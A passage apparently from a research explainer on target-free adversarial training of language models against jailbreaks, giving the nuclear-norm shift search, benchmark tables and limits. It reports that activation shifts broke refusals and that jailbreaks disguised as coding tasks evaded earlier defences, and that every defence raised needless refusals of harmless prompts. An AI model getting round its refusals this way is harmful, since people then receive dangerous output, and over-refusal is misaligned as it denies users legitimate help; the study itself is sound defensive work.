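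Their method looks for 64 different shifts at once, without a scripted answer. It adds each shift to the activations in layer 10 and measures the average change in layer 20 over eight harmful prompts. These changes form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the search maximises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values:

$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_{64}} \|C(v_1,\dots,v_{64})\|_* \quad \text{with every } \|v_k\| = 1$$

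The nuclear norm rewards changes that are both large and different from one another. Two identical changes of length 1 have a norm of about 1.41, while two at right angles have a norm of 2. The model then learns to refuse harmful prompts under every shift and to stay close to its original answers on ordinary prompts.

This search doesn't check whether the model produces a harmful answer. But in one recorded run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% to around 70% within a few steps, so large changes in layer 20 usually broke the refusal. The search also doesn't use the model's loss, so it is a borderline case of adversarial training. It counts as adversarial training here because it repeatedly looks for ways to disrupt the current model.

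Chen and colleagues tested the method against seven kinds of jailbreak. Each cell below gives the average StrongREJECT score on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is safer, followed by the percentage of harmless borderline prompts refused. The "best earlier method" is the one with the lowest average score of the four they compared.

| Model | No defence | Scripted answer | Best earlier method | Target-free |
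|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 / 5.6 | 10.2 / 21.5 | 8.7 / 15.4 | 4.1 / 12.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.7 / 10.0 | 6.6 / 38.4 | 6.3 / 27.4 | 4.2 / 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 / 1.2 | 12.7 / 4.7 | 10.9 / 3.3 | 5.3 / 4.2 |

Much of the improvement came from requests disguised as programming tasks. The earlier methods barely reduced the scores for these requests, leaving them between 18 and 23, while target-free training reduced them to between 6 and 9. This is good evidence that target-free training protects against a kind of change nobody had put into the training data.

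The over-refusal figures are harder to generalise. Every defence increased needless refusals, though target-free training added fewer than the alternatives on two of the three models. But its training data included 1,000 borderline prompts from the same benchmark as the test prompts, so it may do worse on other kinds of harmless requests.

In a separate test on Qwen, fine-tuning on refusals without any shifts left the model much easier to jailbreak. Training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 shifts worked as well as training on all of them, which supports the idea that variety matters more than quantity.

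People still supply the refusals and sort the training prompts into harmful and harmless. They also choose the two layers, the number of shifts and their strength. The strength was 15 for Qwen but 1.5 for Llama and Mistral, and on Qwen a higher value caused more over-refusal without improving robustness. People need a set of test attacks to find a good value, as they do for the radius of an embedding shift.
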